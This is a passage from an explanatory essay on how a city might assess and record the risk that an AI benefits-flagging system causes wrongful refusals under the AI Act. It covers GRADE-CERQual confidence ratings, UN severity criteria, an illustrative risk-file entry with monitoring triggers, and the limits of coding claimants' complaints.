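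However, the city should not call its result a GRADE-CERQual rating. The method is for findings from reviews that combine several research studies, and Lewin and colleagues had no experience of using it on texts that don't come from formal research, such as blogs and newspaper reports. Complaint letters are much like these texts. The four questions are still worth asking about complaints, but the rules for combining the answers are less well supported. Starting from high confidence is also generous when the organisation doing the rating would benefit from the finding. A provider that interviewed three satisfied users could start with high confidence that users find its system fair, and the rating would then depend entirely on how strictly it judged its own data.

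Even experienced researchers misapply GRADE-CERQual. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* (Wainwright, Zahroh and colleagues, 2023) examined 233 reviews that had used the method and found serious misuse in 97 (42%). For example, some used it to grade the quality of individual studies instead of confidence in a finding. Several members of the team that runs GRADE-CERQual took part in the evaluation and may have judged correct use strictly. But 225 of the 233 reviews were in health research, where the method began, and people in AI companies are unlikely to do better without training.

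There is little sign yet that AI assessments use these methods. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an assessment under the AI Act, or a trial of one, that includes every step from a sampling plan to a confidence rating. The nearest examples are reviews of other technology in health care. In *Health workers’ perceptions and experiences of using mHealth technologies*, a review about mobile devices in primary care, three authors rated confidence in each finding and a fourth checked 40% of the ratings. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle*, a review of robots in hospitals, mentions confidence in individual findings but also presents GRADE-CERQual as a way to assess the quality of the included studies, the kind of misuse that Wainwright and colleagues describe.

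### How severe the harm is

Confidence in a finding is separate from its severity, since a finding can be certain but trivial. To judge severity, the city can use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the official commentary, reproduced in Shift's *PILLAR 2*, companies judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediable character is the extent to which it cannot be put right. The AI Act does not require anyone to use these criteria, but its definition of risk refers to severity without explaining how to assess it.

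The city needs the interviews for two of the three. They show that most of the five claimants borrowed money for a few weeks, and that one fell behind with her rent and lost her flat. The city can pay her the missing benefit, but it cannot restore the flat or the school place her son lost when they moved. For scope, it should use the estimate from the random check, because the five interviewees and 20 complainants are only the people it knows about.

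Using these criteria alongside a grade for probability can count the same fact twice. This happens if the city grades the probability as high because 3% of decisions are affected, then raises the severity because 3% of decisions means 300 people. It is safer to judge severity from scale and remediability, and to record the number of people separately.

Small providers can't rely on their size to avoid this work. According to the UN commentary, small companies may have simpler procedures, but those with severe impacts need corresponding measures whatever their size.

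### The entry in the risk file

The May 2026 draft standard on risk management, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, defines a record as a document "stating results achieved or providing evidence of activities performed". A risk management file is the set of records and other documents that risk management produces. The draft distinguishes a hazard from the hazardous situation and the harm it can lead to. This distinction is useful in the example because the city could intervene at any of these points. The city's entry might look like this.

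| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system flags claims without giving clerks a reason, possibly more often when claimants share a bank account |
| Hazardous situation | A clerk refuses a flagged claim and cannot explain why |
| Harm | A household loses benefit it is entitled to and cannot argue against the refusal |
| Evidence | 20 of 60 complaints, with 10 more in dispute (kappa 0.66); 6 of 200 random files; 5 of 20 interviewees found through an advice centre |
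| Evidence against | 2 of the 6 files involve no shared account; 5 of the 6 come from one office |
| Confidence | Moderate that it happens; low that shared accounts contribute |
| Frequency | About 3% of decisions (95% interval 1.1% to 6.4%), or 15% of refusals |
| Severity | High: several weeks without income; one family lost its home, which back payment cannot restore |
| Decision | Not acceptable. The system will show clerks the reasons for each flag, and clerks must write a specific reason before refusing. Engineers will test the effect of shared accounts by 30 June. The city will reopen the refusals it has identified |
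| Person responsible | Head of benefits |
| Trigger for action | Every quarter, check 200 random decisions. If four or more are unexplained refusals, clerks stop using the flags until the cause is fixed. Any report of lost housing or missed medical treatment goes to the head of benefits within two working days |
| Original accounts | Complaints 1 to 60 and interview transcripts, without names, in the restricted folder |

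The draft defines objective evidence broadly enough to allow every item in the evidence row. Most consultation reports lack a decision row. If the city had decided to do nothing, it should have recorded that decision and its reasons in that row, so that an assessor or a court could judge those reasons.

The trigger should catch a failed repair without stopping work over chance fluctuations. If the trigger is four cases in a check of 200 files, it would be met about 85% of the time if the rate stayed at 3%. If the repair cut the rate to 0.5%, the check would raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time. Even after a quarter with no cases in 200 files, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

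Loss of housing or medical treatment has a separate rule because these harms are too serious for the city to wait for a count. The city may also have reason to consider that the system presents a risk under Article 79(1) long before the quarterly check. Its duties to report and suspend would then apply whether or not the trigger had been met.

### What coding leaves out

Many people who work with interviews would object to much of this. A claimant might write two pages about standing at the counter with her son, who had to interpret for her, while a clerk turned the screen away and told them that the computer had decided. If the coder enters only "yes", the record omits her humiliation and the fact that a child had to interpret. Lewin and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers object even to combining published studies, arguing that this undermines the integrity of the original work.

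Once a code becomes an indicator, people also start working to satisfy it. Clerks who must write a specific reason before refusing a claim may paste a phrase that passes the check, such as "income evidence inconsistent", into every file. Recorded unexplained refusals would fall to zero, but claimants would be no better informed. The reviews that misused GRADE-CERQual suggest a similar danger, that a respected label can make an assessment look rigorous when nobody has followed the method.

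The usual reply is that the city can keep the original accounts beside the indicator. GRADE-CERQual already does something similar. Lewin and colleagues recommend presenting findings in three layers: a full account that may include people's own words, a table of the judgements behind each rating, and a short summary for decision-makers. Someone who doubts the summary can check the full account. Amsterdam's public page reduced the Participation Council's demand to stop to "valuable input" and gave readers no way to trace that phrase back to the original demand.

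This reply is good, but it works only if somebody reads the originals. A busy manager will look only at the 3%. The city could require whoever signs the entry to read at least five of the accounts first, including one that the coders disagreed about and one that contradicts the finding. An assessor could do the same with accounts picked at random, and would soon notice if "yes" covered things that had little in common. Reading a few refusals in full would also reveal the pasted sentence, which would not show up in the quarterly count.

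Keeping the accounts can put the people who gave them at risk. A claimant in a small town may be recognisable from her son's age and her street even without her name, and the clerk she criticised may handle her next claim. The city should tell people before the interview who will be able to read their words, deny clerks access to the folder and let interviewees withdraw. Some will then say less or refuse to take part. The city should record how many refuse, because they may have the most to fear from it.

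Without coding, though, the city would have 60 letters and no agreed way to tell whether the problem was growing. It would probably act on the letters the manager remembered, which tend to be the best written or the angriest. The mother at the counter would have to rely on her son to write a memorable complaint.
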